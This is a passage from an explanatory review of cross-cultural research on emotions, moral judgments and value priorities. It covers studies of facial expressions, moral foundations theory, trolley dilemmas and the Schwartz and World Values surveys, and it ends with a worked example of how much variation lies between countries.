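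In a second experiment, 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards of about the same age picked out the person who was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47%). Crivelli and colleagues note that Māori men make a similar face in war dances to frighten their audience. The Trobrianders also chose the gasp most often for fear (39%), so its meaning seems ambiguous rather than reversed.

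In an article by Suttie (2017), the psychologist Disa Sauter questions whether Crivelli's findings are consistent across studies, and Jessica Tracy argues that the many studies since Ekman's, taken together, support something universal. Tracy found that isolated villagers in Burkina Faso recognized displays of pride, and *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reports a similar result from Fiji. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies in Tanzania that found little evidence of universal recognition.

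### Emotions as constructions

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who worked on the Himba study, and Russell, who worked on the Trobriand one, defend versions of *constructionism*. On this view, the shared part of emotion is *core affect*, a feeling that varies in how pleasant it is (*valence*) and how activated or calm the person is (*arousal*). People turn this feeling into a particular emotion by interpreting it with concepts from their language and culture. A pounding heart before a speech, for instance, could become fear in one person and excitement in another.

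To support the view that people use the meanings of emotion words to interpret faces, Gendron and colleagues cite experiments in which American students became worse at recognizing expressions when researchers temporarily made those meanings harder to bring to mind. Patients who have lost the meanings of words through brain damage have similar trouble. Facial expressions also vary more than the theory of basic emotions suggests. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable expressions.

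This is good evidence that concepts help people read faces, but weaker evidence that concepts create the feelings, since a patient who can no longer sort photographs of sad people may still feel sad.

### The reply from large samples

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner think both sides have relied on too few faces and emotions. They accept that expressions vary, but argue that people distinguish many more than six feelings, and that most of these are similar across cultures. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used software to search 6 million videos from 144 countries for 16 kinds of expression and the situations in which they appeared, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression tended to appear in particular situations, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

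Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) argues that this method has the advantage of recording what people do rather than what they say about a photograph. But people labeled the faces used to train the software, so it reproduces their judgments of what counts as, say, triumph. People who appear in online videos have also usually watched many such videos. The study therefore shows that expressions are similar across the connected world, while the Himba and Trobriand studies tested whether they are similar without that contact.

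In later work, people in different countries labeled expressions for themselves. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 participants in six countries imitated faces from photographs and rated, in their own languages, what their expressions conveyed. Deep-learning software identified 28 dimensions of meaning, 21 of which were strongly similar across the six countries.

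Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, came closer to measuring feelings themselves. Participants in North America, Europe and Japan watched evocative videos and reported their feelings in English or Japanese. For many specific feelings, reports in the two languages correlated above 0.9, compared with 0.74 for valence and about zero for arousal.

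This is a problem for constructionists, who would expect people to share valence and arousal most. The result for arousal may partly reflect a question that translates badly, and Japan is a rich country with a lot of Western media. Still, the findings suggest that, at least in such countries, people feel much the same about the same events. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, work for Hume AI, which sells software for interpreting emotional expression, so replications by others would be especially useful.

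### What emotion words mean

Researchers can also compare emotions across languages, without using photographs. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied words from 2,474 languages in 20 families. They looked for *colexification*, in which a language uses one word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of Russian "ruka", which means both "arm" and "hand". Because people tend to give one name to things they consider similar, Jackson and colleagues used these double meanings to map which emotions each language family treats as close.

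The maps differed a great deal. "Anger", for example, was close to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and, according to *Beyond English*, more closely associated with pride in Austronesian ones. Some Austronesian languages use the same word for love and pity. Neighbouring families had more similar maps, which suggests that peoples borrow meanings from each other or inherit them from common ancestors. But in every part of the world, languages rarely used the same word for pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and arousal also helped predict which emotions were close.

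Jackson's findings fit constructionism better than Cowen's do, but words are an uncertain guide to feelings. Russian usually uses one word for both arm and hand, yet Russians can tell the two apart. Similarly, someone whose language has a single word for love and pity may still know which one they feel for a beggar. The shared word could equally reflect a difference in what people expect from love, such as more tenderness towards the weak. The maps can't show which explanation is right.

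### What the two sides agree on

Ekman accepted that culture matters. He proposed that people learn *display rules* about when to show an emotion and when to hide it, so the same feeling can look different in Tokyo and New York. Russell accepts what he calls *minimal universality*, which he describes in *Facial expressions of emotion* as the view that people everywhere can infer something about others' feelings from their faces. Neither side denies that people everywhere have pleasant and unpleasant feelings, or that smiles are unusually easy to recognize. Voices show a similar pattern. *Hearing emotion in voices*, in *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that Himba listeners agreed on sounds of amusement about as well as Americans did, at around 80%, but not on the other emotions tested.

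Most of the dispute over faces has little bearing on shared values. A Trobriander and a Spaniard who disagree about which face is threatening presumably both want to avoid an attack. How similar people's feelings are matters more. If the constructionists are right, people might share only a preference for pleasant states over unpleasant ones, whereas Cowen and Keltner's view implies that people share the capacity for many specific feelings, including awe, amusement and love.

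The classic experiments can't settle how much of what people value is shared across cultures, because they mostly tested unpleasant emotions. Only one of Ekman's six emotions is clearly pleasant, and the smile was the only pleasant expression in the Himba study. A participant who recognized the smile could have seen it as joy, affection, pride or just a sign that the person felt good. The stories told to the Fore named some causes of emotion, such as a child's death, but the experiments did not compare what causes each emotion in different cultures. They therefore can't show whether two peoples feel joy at the same events, such as a wedding or the burning of an enemy village.

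### Which feelings people want

Even if people everywhere can feel excitement, they may differ in how much of it they want. The American psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes *actual affect*, how people usually feel, from *ideal affect*, how they would like to feel. In 2006 Tsai and her colleagues asked students how often they would ideally have various feelings. European Americans wanted excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and wanted calm and peacefulness less. Asian Americans valued both kinds of feeling highly. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* reports that people in Latin America also tend to prefer excitement to calm, and that people whose actual feelings are further from their ideal tend to be more depressed.

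Both groups value calm and excitement, but they differ on average in which they prioritize, and many Americans prefer calm. The differences also extend to more specific emotions. In *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions*, Dutch and Hong Kong students differed considerably in how pleasant they considered various emotions and how much they thought their societies valued them.

Children seem to learn some of these preferences early. Tsai and her colleagues found in 2007 that characters in bestselling American storybooks had broader, more excited smiles than those in Taiwanese ones. European American preschoolers also preferred excited smiles and exciting activities more than Taiwanese children did. When the researchers read children either an exciting or a calm story, those who heard the exciting one became more interested in lively activities, in both cultures. Hearing such stories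 for years might have a lasting effect on children's preferences, although a single story is unlikely to.

Cultures differ in how much people want to avoid feeling bad. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* found that Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Mexicans did. It also cites similar differences between Americans and people in China, Ecuador and Germany. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) found the same difference in sympathy cards. German cards focused more on pain and loss, and American cards more on comforting memories and the hope of healing. Both kinds of card were written for people in mourning, so Germans and Americans recognized the same grief but disagreed about how much of it a mourner should be encouraged to feel.

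## Questionnaires and interviews on what counts as moral

People disagree about the duties of mourning at least as much as about how sad a mourner should be. Brahmins, the highest-ranking Hindu castes, consider it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, because this breaks their rules about the pollution that death brings. Most Americans would not find a haircut disrespectful. So to find out how much of morality people share, researchers have to ask which acts people treat as moral matters at all.

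### Shweder's three ethics

For *Culture and moral development* (1987), the American anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Mahapatra and Miller interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 about what counts as moral. They spoke to families in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. The Indian families were either Brahmins or "Untouchables". The interviewers described 39 acts, including breaches of rules about food, clothing and the roles of men and women, as well as cases of harm and injustice.

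The Americans regarded some of these rules as conventions that another society could reasonably do without, while all the Indian groups treated them as obligations for everyone everywhere. The researchers concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention.

Shweder later proposed that people everywhere draw on three moral codes, sometimes called the "Big Three", but rely on them to different degrees:

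- **The ethics of autonomy** treats a person as an individual with preferences. Its main concerns are harm, rights and justice.
- **The ethics of community** treats a person as the holder of a role in a family, caste or other group. It requires duty, respect and obedience.
- **The ethics of divinity** treats a person as a spiritual being who should stay pure. It condemns disgusting or degrading acts even if they hurt nobody.

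Shweder thought that the secular West had narrowed morality to the first code. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues objected that the Indians might have been thinking about harm too. One of the 39 acts was a widow eating fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would presumably agree that insulting one's husband is wrong. On this reading, the two groups share a moral rule but disagree about whether fish has this effect and whether a dead man's spirit can be offended.

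Turiel's objection probably explains some taboos, but a widow's neighbours would still condemn her for eating fish, whether they differ from Americans in their values or only in their beliefs. She may not accept the rule herself. *Moral lives across cultures* criticizes cultural psychologists for overlooking how often people disagree with their own culture's norms, resist them and sometimes change them.

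### Offensive stories without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) responded to Turiel in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* with five stories about acts that would offend people in both Brazil and the United States but hurt nobody. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but then is too busy to go. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In the last story, which only adults heard, a man has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it.

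The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer north-east. Half were children aged 10 to 12, and half were adults aged 19 to 26. The adults with high social status were university students. The adults with low status included maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, night-school pupils in Recife, and people walking past a McDonald's in Philadelphia.

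After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether anyone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described one country where people often did the same thing and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. The table shows the average percentage of stories for which the adults gave each answer.

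| Adults | Someone is hurt | It would bother me | Stop or punish the person | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40% | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, high status | 41% | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 51% | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 35% | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34% | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 28% | 65% | 19% | 14% |

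Moral judgments differed more by social class than by nation. Poorer adults in Philadelphia gave much the same judgments as poorer adults in Recife, and very different ones from students at the nearby university.

The Philadelphia students were bothered by 65% of the stories but wanted someone to intervene in only 19%. They disliked these acts as much as most other groups did, but differed mainly in thinking that dislike was no reason to interfere.

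Each group had only 30 people, and the groups differed in more than class. In Philadelphia, all the poorer participants were Black and most were Baptists, while all the students were white. But everyone in the Porto Alegre sample was white, and answers there also differed by class.

### Five foundations, then six

In 2004 Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who had led the Brazilian study, and Craig Joseph proposed *moral foundations theory*. According to the theory, evolution prepared people to respond to a few kinds of moral concern, and each culture builds its own morality on them. The first version had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The seven cooperative rules that Curry and his colleagues looked for in ethnographies overlap with this list but do not include purity.

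In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the theory and its questionnaire. They wrote 116 statements, tested them in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China, and kept 36. Participants rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

The main change was to split fairness in two. *Equality* is the concern that people should receive equal treatment and outcomes, and *proportionality* is the concern that they should receive what their effort or merit deserves. People who all say they value fairness can want very different things. Someone who values equality might want everyone to earn the same, while someone who values proportionality might want hard workers to earn more. The two concerns were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 on average across 19 countries. The correlation was highest in the United Arab Emirates,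 at 0.47, and about zero in Belgium.

The figures for the 19 countries come from an online survey of 3,902 people, about 205 in each. The researchers chose participants to reflect each country's mix of ages and sexes. The table shows average scores in six of the countries.

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
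| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Care had the highest or second-highest average in 17 of the 19 countries, all except Mexico and Peru, and equality or purity always had the lowest. This pattern suggests a shared order of priorities, but it could also come from the wording of the statements, since it is much easier to agree that compassion is a virtue than that everyone should have the same income.

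Countries differed most over purity, which the questionnaire measures with statements about chastity, foul language and treating the body as sacred. The gap between Egypt and Ireland was about twice as large as the typical spread of scores within either country. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. But more than four-fifths of the Muslims surveyed lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, so it is hard to separate the effect of Islam from that of the region.

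The relationships between the foundations also vary by country. In American data, people who cared most about harm and equality were not especially likely to value loyalty, authority and purity, which helps explain why American liberals and conservatives seem to have different moralities. In most of the 19 countries, Atari and colleagues found no such division.

PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports the researchers' caution that everyone in the survey was educated enough to complete it online. In Brazil and Philadelphia, the people with the least schooling were the most likely to condemn harmless acts, so an online survey may miss much of the moral disagreement within each country.

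### What scores can and cannot be compared

The earlier questionnaire often failed tests of measurement invariance. In 2020 Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier published a test of a 20-question version with students in 27 countries, split into three sets of nine. In every country in the first set, the five-foundation model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. Such a correlation is impossible, and usually means that people's answers do not distinguish that many separate concerns. Iurino and Saucier revised the model to suit those nine countries. The revised model avoided such errors in six countries in the second set but only two in the third.

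They accepted that a longer questionnaire, or one with randomly ordered questions, might have done better, but two other questionnaires had done better with the same participants. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion from data on 30 societies, although it found that individual questions were related to the foundations differently in Western and non-Western cultures. Atari and colleagues object that it sorted societies into only those two groups, which puts Iran and Japan, for example, in the same group.

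When invariance fails, researchers can still make some comparisons. If the same concerns emerge in each country but the questions measure them better in some countries than in others, researchers can say that people distinguish the same concerns, but not who holds them more strongly. If only the averages are unreliable, they can ask whether religious people, for example, care more about purity than others in their country do, and whether this gap is larger in one country than another. They can also compare answers to a single question, as long as they don't treat it as a measure of a whole foundation.

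Atari and colleagues used a method that estimates averages when most questions work the same way across countries. It tolerates differences in up to about a quarter of the results for individual questions. Five of the six foundations stayed within that limit, but for purity, about 40% of the questions' baseline levels differed. The statement that the body is like a temple was the least consistent. The differences came mostly from Argentina and Chile, so they probably do not explain the gap between Egypt and Ireland, but the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

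### Gray's case that morality is about harm

The American psychologist Kurt Gray rejects the idea of separate foundations. He argues that people judge an act immoral to the extent that it fits a single template, in which someone intentionally hurts a vulnerable victim. The victim might be a soul, a child or society. On this view, people who condemn the man with the chicken sense that he is doing harm, even if a psychologist has told them he isn't. In 2014 Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported that Americans who had to judge supposedly harmless offences quickly were more likely to see a victim in them than those who had time to think.

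Defenders of the view that morality has several foundations can cite the Brazilian study, because its interviewers asked directly about harm. Participants named a victim in only 13% of cases, not counting the person who did the act. When Haidt and colleagues counted only the stories that a participant had called harmless but offensive, most groups condemned at least as large a share as before. Except among the elite students, how much an act bothered people predicted their moral judgments better than whether they thought it harmful. Atari and colleagues add that theories of a single moral concern have little in their favour except simplicity, and that Western researchers developed them with Western participants.

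These replies are stronger against a narrow idea of harm than against Gray's broader one. A person may feel that incest damages a family and still answer "no" when asked whether anyone was hurt. But Gray's theory becomes harder to test as it counts more kinds of harm, a problem it shares with the theory of morality as cooperation.

If Gray is right, people everywhere share one moral concern, avoiding harm, but this adds little to the value core because the concern is so abstract. People who see harm in what a widow eats would enforce a rule against harm in ways that others would find cruel.

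### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Western law and everyday morality usually treat deliberate harm as much worse than accidental harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people elsewhere agree. The researchers read short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Tsimane', and in two Western ones, Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hits another person, poisons a well, takes a bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions the act is deliberate or the person has a motive for it, and in others it is an accident or the person has a reason to avoid it.

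Overall, the odds of a harsher judgment were about five times as high when the story suggested intent. The effect was largest for theft, where the odds were 20 times as high, and smallest for the food taboo, at 1.5 times. Intent mattered most in the two Western societies. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that these judgments are comparable. He argues in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the Yasawans may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale each time. The thief and victim in the story were also strangers, and Yasawans are more tolerant of stealing from outsiders. Clark Barrett agreed in reply that different interpretations of the stories might explain some or even all of the variation.

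The Yasawans did not point to the middle for every story, however. Like people in virtually every other society in the study, they judged a man much less harshly for hitting someone if he did it in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles also judged a man less harshly if he was insane or had made an honest mistake, but the Yasawans did not.

People can also understand intentions without always letting them count. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community must repair the damage, and innocent people may suffer for it. Yet the same people understand that the couple meant no harm. This suggests that the capacity to weigh intentions is shared, and that societies differ in when they think intentions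 should count.

### Trolleys and self-driving cars

Philosophers invented the *trolley problem* to test when people think it right to sacrifice one life to save several. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put three versions of it to 70,000 visitors to a website. In each, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers:

- In *Switch*, a man can divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker.
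- In *Loop*, he can divert it to a track where it will hit one worker, whose body will stop it from reaching the five.
- In *Footbridge*, he can push a large man in front of it.

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch and least willing in Footbridge. Averaged across countries, 81% were willing in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a similar study of 45 countries found much the same.

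Acceptance of the sacrifice varied by country and was among the lowest in China and Japan. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted it more where *relational mobility* was higher, meaning it was easier to make new friends and leave old ones. The researchers suggest that supporting the sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. The link came mostly from Asian countries, so it could reflect something else about those countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance among farming villagers in Nicaragua, although people in such small communities usually know one another well.

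The shared order is impressive, but about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. The order also describes countries rather than individuals. An average of 51% means that participants in a typical country were split about evenly on whether to push the man.

Researchers built the *Moral Machine* website mainly to ask whom a self-driving car should save if its brakes failed. In 2018 they published nearly 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were to save people rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old.

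Countries fell into three broad clusters. The Western one included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one was mostly Latin American. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving people over pets. So people who broadly agree about which lives to save first may still choose differently when two considerations conflict, as when a car must hit either one child or two pensioners.

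### A promise to a dying mother

When told about a son who broke his promise to visit his mother's grave, 57% of the poorer adults in Recife wanted someone to stop or punish him, compared with 3% of the Philadelphia students. Asked about a country where people often broke such promises, 87% of the Recife group and 20% of the students condemned the custom.

Two people could disagree in this way even if both valued all six foundations. A cleaner in Recife, for example, might think that a son owes his mother loyalty and respect, that he should repay her for raising him, and that her spirit suffers when he stays away. A student in Philadelphia might also believe in loving one's mother and keeping promises, but think that the dead cannot suffer and that punishing a grieving man is cruel. Both appeal to care, but only the cleaner believes the dead mother can still be hurt.

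They could also want opposite laws. Since 2013, Chinese law has required adult children who live apart from their elderly parents to visit or contact them often, and a court in the city of Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her mother at least once every two months. The cleaner might want every country to have such a law and extend it to visiting graves. The student might want to abolish such laws everywhere, as a violation of people's right to run their own lives.

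Sincerity might not win either of them much sympathy. In one of Barrett and colleagues' stories, a man hits a weak person because he believes that toughening people up is praiseworthy. His belief did not excuse him in any of the ten societies. People may be more forgiving about a neglected grave than about violence. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* also found that people condemned wrongs less severely if they happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of them. The cleaner may therefore care little about how sons behave in Philadelphia, but would probably care more if Philadelphia's rules also applied in Recife.

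## National surveys of values and how far countries differ

The cleaner and the student may also disagree about how much success, excitement or safety matters, though most people would not call these moral questions. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist in Jerusalem, tried to cover all such goals with ten basic values. He derived them from three requirements that every society has to meet: people's bodily needs, social coordination, and the survival of the group.

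### Ten values in a circle

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate 56 or 57 specific values, such as "wealth" or "forgiving", as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, averaged the ratings within each of the ten basic values. They adjusted the ratings to give every country the same overall average, because people in some countries rate everything more highly. The table shows their results for 13 countries.

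| Value | Goal | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 |
| Security | A safe and stable life and society | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | 4.19 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 3.85 |
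| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 |

Schwartz places the ten values in a circle. Starting from universalism, the order is benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. People can usually pursue neighbouring values together, as a skydiver pursues both excitement and pleasure. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who wants constant novelty will find it hard to keep life safe and orderly. To test the arrangement, researchers map the values, placing those that people tend to rate alike close together.

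*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested it on 53,472 people. Across the groups as a whole, the values fell in exactly the predicted order. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same questionnaire distinguished the 19 values among 9,590 Chinese participants aged 11 to 60. If the circle holds everywhere, people in very different places face the same conflicts between values, though they may resolve them in opposite ways.

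### The common order of priorities

Schwartz and Bardi also asked whether people in different countries rank the values in the same order. Besides the 13 samples in the table, which were representative of the population or nearly so, they had ratings from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked highest, followed by self-direction and universalism. Power ranked lowest, with tradition and stimulation just above it. They then correlated each sample's ten ratings with the average of the other samples. For 83% of samples, the correlation was at least 0.80.

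Children seem to learn this order early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports the same order among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, although all six countries studied were European or had populations mostly of European descent.

These results are better evidence of shared priorities than Pew's question about religion, because they compare many goods on one scale. But a sample can have a correlation of 0.80 with the common order and still rank several values very differently. American students and Singaporean teachers both reached 0.89, although the students ranked achievement second, hedonism third and universalism only seventh, and the teachers ranked security first and self-direction fifth. A sample that puts benevolence near the top and power at the bottom will match the common order fairly well, even if it ranks many of the values in between differently.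 Yet people who rank achievement above equality would probably want a very different society from people who rank equality above achievement.

The correlations also compare averages, which can hide disagreement within a country. Suppose a devout third of a country rates tradition at 6.5 and everyone else rates it at 1. The country's average would be 2.8, almost the same as the figure in the table. Tradition would rank near the bottom nationally, even though it might be the most important thing in life to that third.

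### Who took part

The 13 nearly representative samples covered different kinds of people. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, the Dutch one of employed men, and the South African one of employed white people in one town. The teachers and students came from many more countries, but they were more educated than most people there.

Schwartz and Bardi found a different order among black Africans. In every sample of black African teachers and students, the average person rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The correlation with the common order was only 0.57 for Ugandan students and 0.64 for Nigerian ones. Answers in some of these samples were unreliable, but this different order appeared so consistently that careless answers are unlikely to explain it.

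Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the cause is household size, which averaged more than ten people in the African samples. In a crowded home with little privacy, people need strict rules to get along, and a child who insists on doing things their own way is a nuisance. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that this is a guess. If it is right, the common order depends partly on living conditions and could change with them. More than a billion people live in sub-Saharan Africa, so the region is a large exception.

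### Ideals and choices

People who rate benevolence above power may be describing the person they would like to be. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings are related to what people do, including how they vote, what they buy and which subjects they study. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who try harder to make a good impression do not rate values as more important.

This evidence shows that differences between people's ratings are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the order of the values is accurate. If everyone overstated how much they value benevolence by two points, the people who value it most would still give it the highest ratings, and those ratings would predict behaviour just as well, but benevolence might belong in the middle of the list.

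Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the order gives some reason to suspect this. They argue that societies teach the values that help groups function. Benevolence keeps families and friends together, self-direction leads people to work hard and solve problems, and the pursuit of power often harms others. But these are also reasons to want other people to be benevolent, whatever one wants for oneself.

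The common order also leaves out some important goods. Schwartz and Bardi excluded eleven of the survey's specific values from the ten because those eleven did not have the same meaning across cultures. They included true friendship, mature love, meaning in life, a spiritual life and health.

Schwartz's newer questionnaires are easier for people with little schooling, who may find it hard to rate abstract principles. Each item describes what is important to someone, and participants say how much that person is like them. Participants still don't have to give up one good for another. The samples are not fully representative either, because each researcher who supplied data to Schwartz and Cieciuch recruited their own participants. In Ghana, Peru and Vietnam, the average age was between 20 and 23.

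Almost all of the 19 values passed the first two checks of measurement invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch consider this enough for comparing the order of values in different countries, but not for comparing average scores. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* cites studies in which a 21-question version in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven of the ten values, and even those failed the third check. A difference in average scores is therefore not enough to show that Swedes, for example, value security less than Greeks.

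### The World Values Survey

Schwartz's values are abstract, and people who agree about benevolence may disagree about what it requires. The World Values Survey uses more specific questions. It began in 1981, and its seventh wave of interviews ended in 2022. In each wave, researchers aim to interview a representative sample of adults in every participating country. They ask about religion, family, work and politics, and whether acts such as divorce and abortion are ever justifiable.

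The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the survey for decades, and his German colleague Christian Welzel summarized many of the differences between countries with two dimensions:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** At the traditional end, people say that God is very important in their lives, take great pride in their nation and want more respect for authority.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** At the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, distrust others and disapprove of homosexuality. At the self-expression end, they are more tolerant and more likely to sign petitions.

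Sweden is near the secular and self-expressive ends. The United States has long been nearly as self-expressive but much more traditional. Russia is fairly secular but nearer the survival end. Inglehart thought that people who grow up in security take survival for granted and come to care more about freedom and self-expression. If he was right, countries should become more alike as they get richer.

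In the survey, interviewers also ask people to pick up to five qualities from a list of those that children can learn at home, including independence, hard work, imagination, tolerance, religious faith and obedience. Someone who picks obedience may have to leave out imagination. The survey of Maasai, Inughuit and American students about character strengths did not require such a choice.

### Countries growing apart

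Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used the survey to test whether countries' values have converged. They analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions asked in all seven waves. For each question, they measured how much the countries' average answers varied.

Countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, all of which concern personal freedom and tolerance. Between the first wave and the last, the spread between countries grew by 141% for homosexuality and 42% for obedience.

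Most of this happened because people in rich Western countries became more permissive, while average views in Asia and Africa changed little. Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who picked obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Canada and Hong Kong both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how justifiable people consider homosexuality, the average rating rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries near each other had become more alike in their values, even as values diverged across the world.

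The set of countries in the survey changed over time, which could have produced a false trend, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were more distinct in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly in the 2010s. The latest waves are therefore better evidence that the gap has lasted than that it is still growing.

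Some norms may be loosening more widely. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of daily life. As in Canada and Hong Kong, norms can become more permissive overall while still differing greatly between societies.

### How much variation lies between countries

Jackson and Medvedev's results seem to contradict those of Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who concluded in *Whence differences in value priorities?* that countries agree more than they disagree about value priorities. Fischer and Schwartz used three large datasets, including World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. On average, differences between countries accounted for only a little over 10% of the variation in people's values.

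People's answers to any question vary partly because countries have different averages and partly because people within each country differ from one another. The *between-country share* is the fraction of the total variation that comes from differences between country averages.

For example, the latest figures on obedience for Australia and Pakistan, 18% and 49%, average 33.5% if the two countries are weighted equally. For a yes-or-no question, the total variation is the proportion who say yes multiplied by the proportion who say no, here 0.335 × 0.665, or 0.223. Each country is 15.5 percentage points from the average, so the variation between them is 0.155 squared, or 0.024. Differences between the two countries therefore account for about 11% of the total variation (0.024 ÷ 0.223).

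So a difference that most people would consider large, between 18% and 49%, puts only 11% of the variation between countries. Fischer and Schwartz's figure is therefore compatible with the differences that Jackson and Medvedev found. Jackson and Medvedev also used a different measure, the distance between countries' averages, and did not divide it by the variation among people in each country. Suppose that 5% of the variation in views of homosexuality had lain between countries in the first wave. If the spread of countries' averages then grew by 141% while disagreement within countries stayed the same, the share between countries would rise to about 23%. This would be a large change, but more than three quarters of the variation would still lie within countries.

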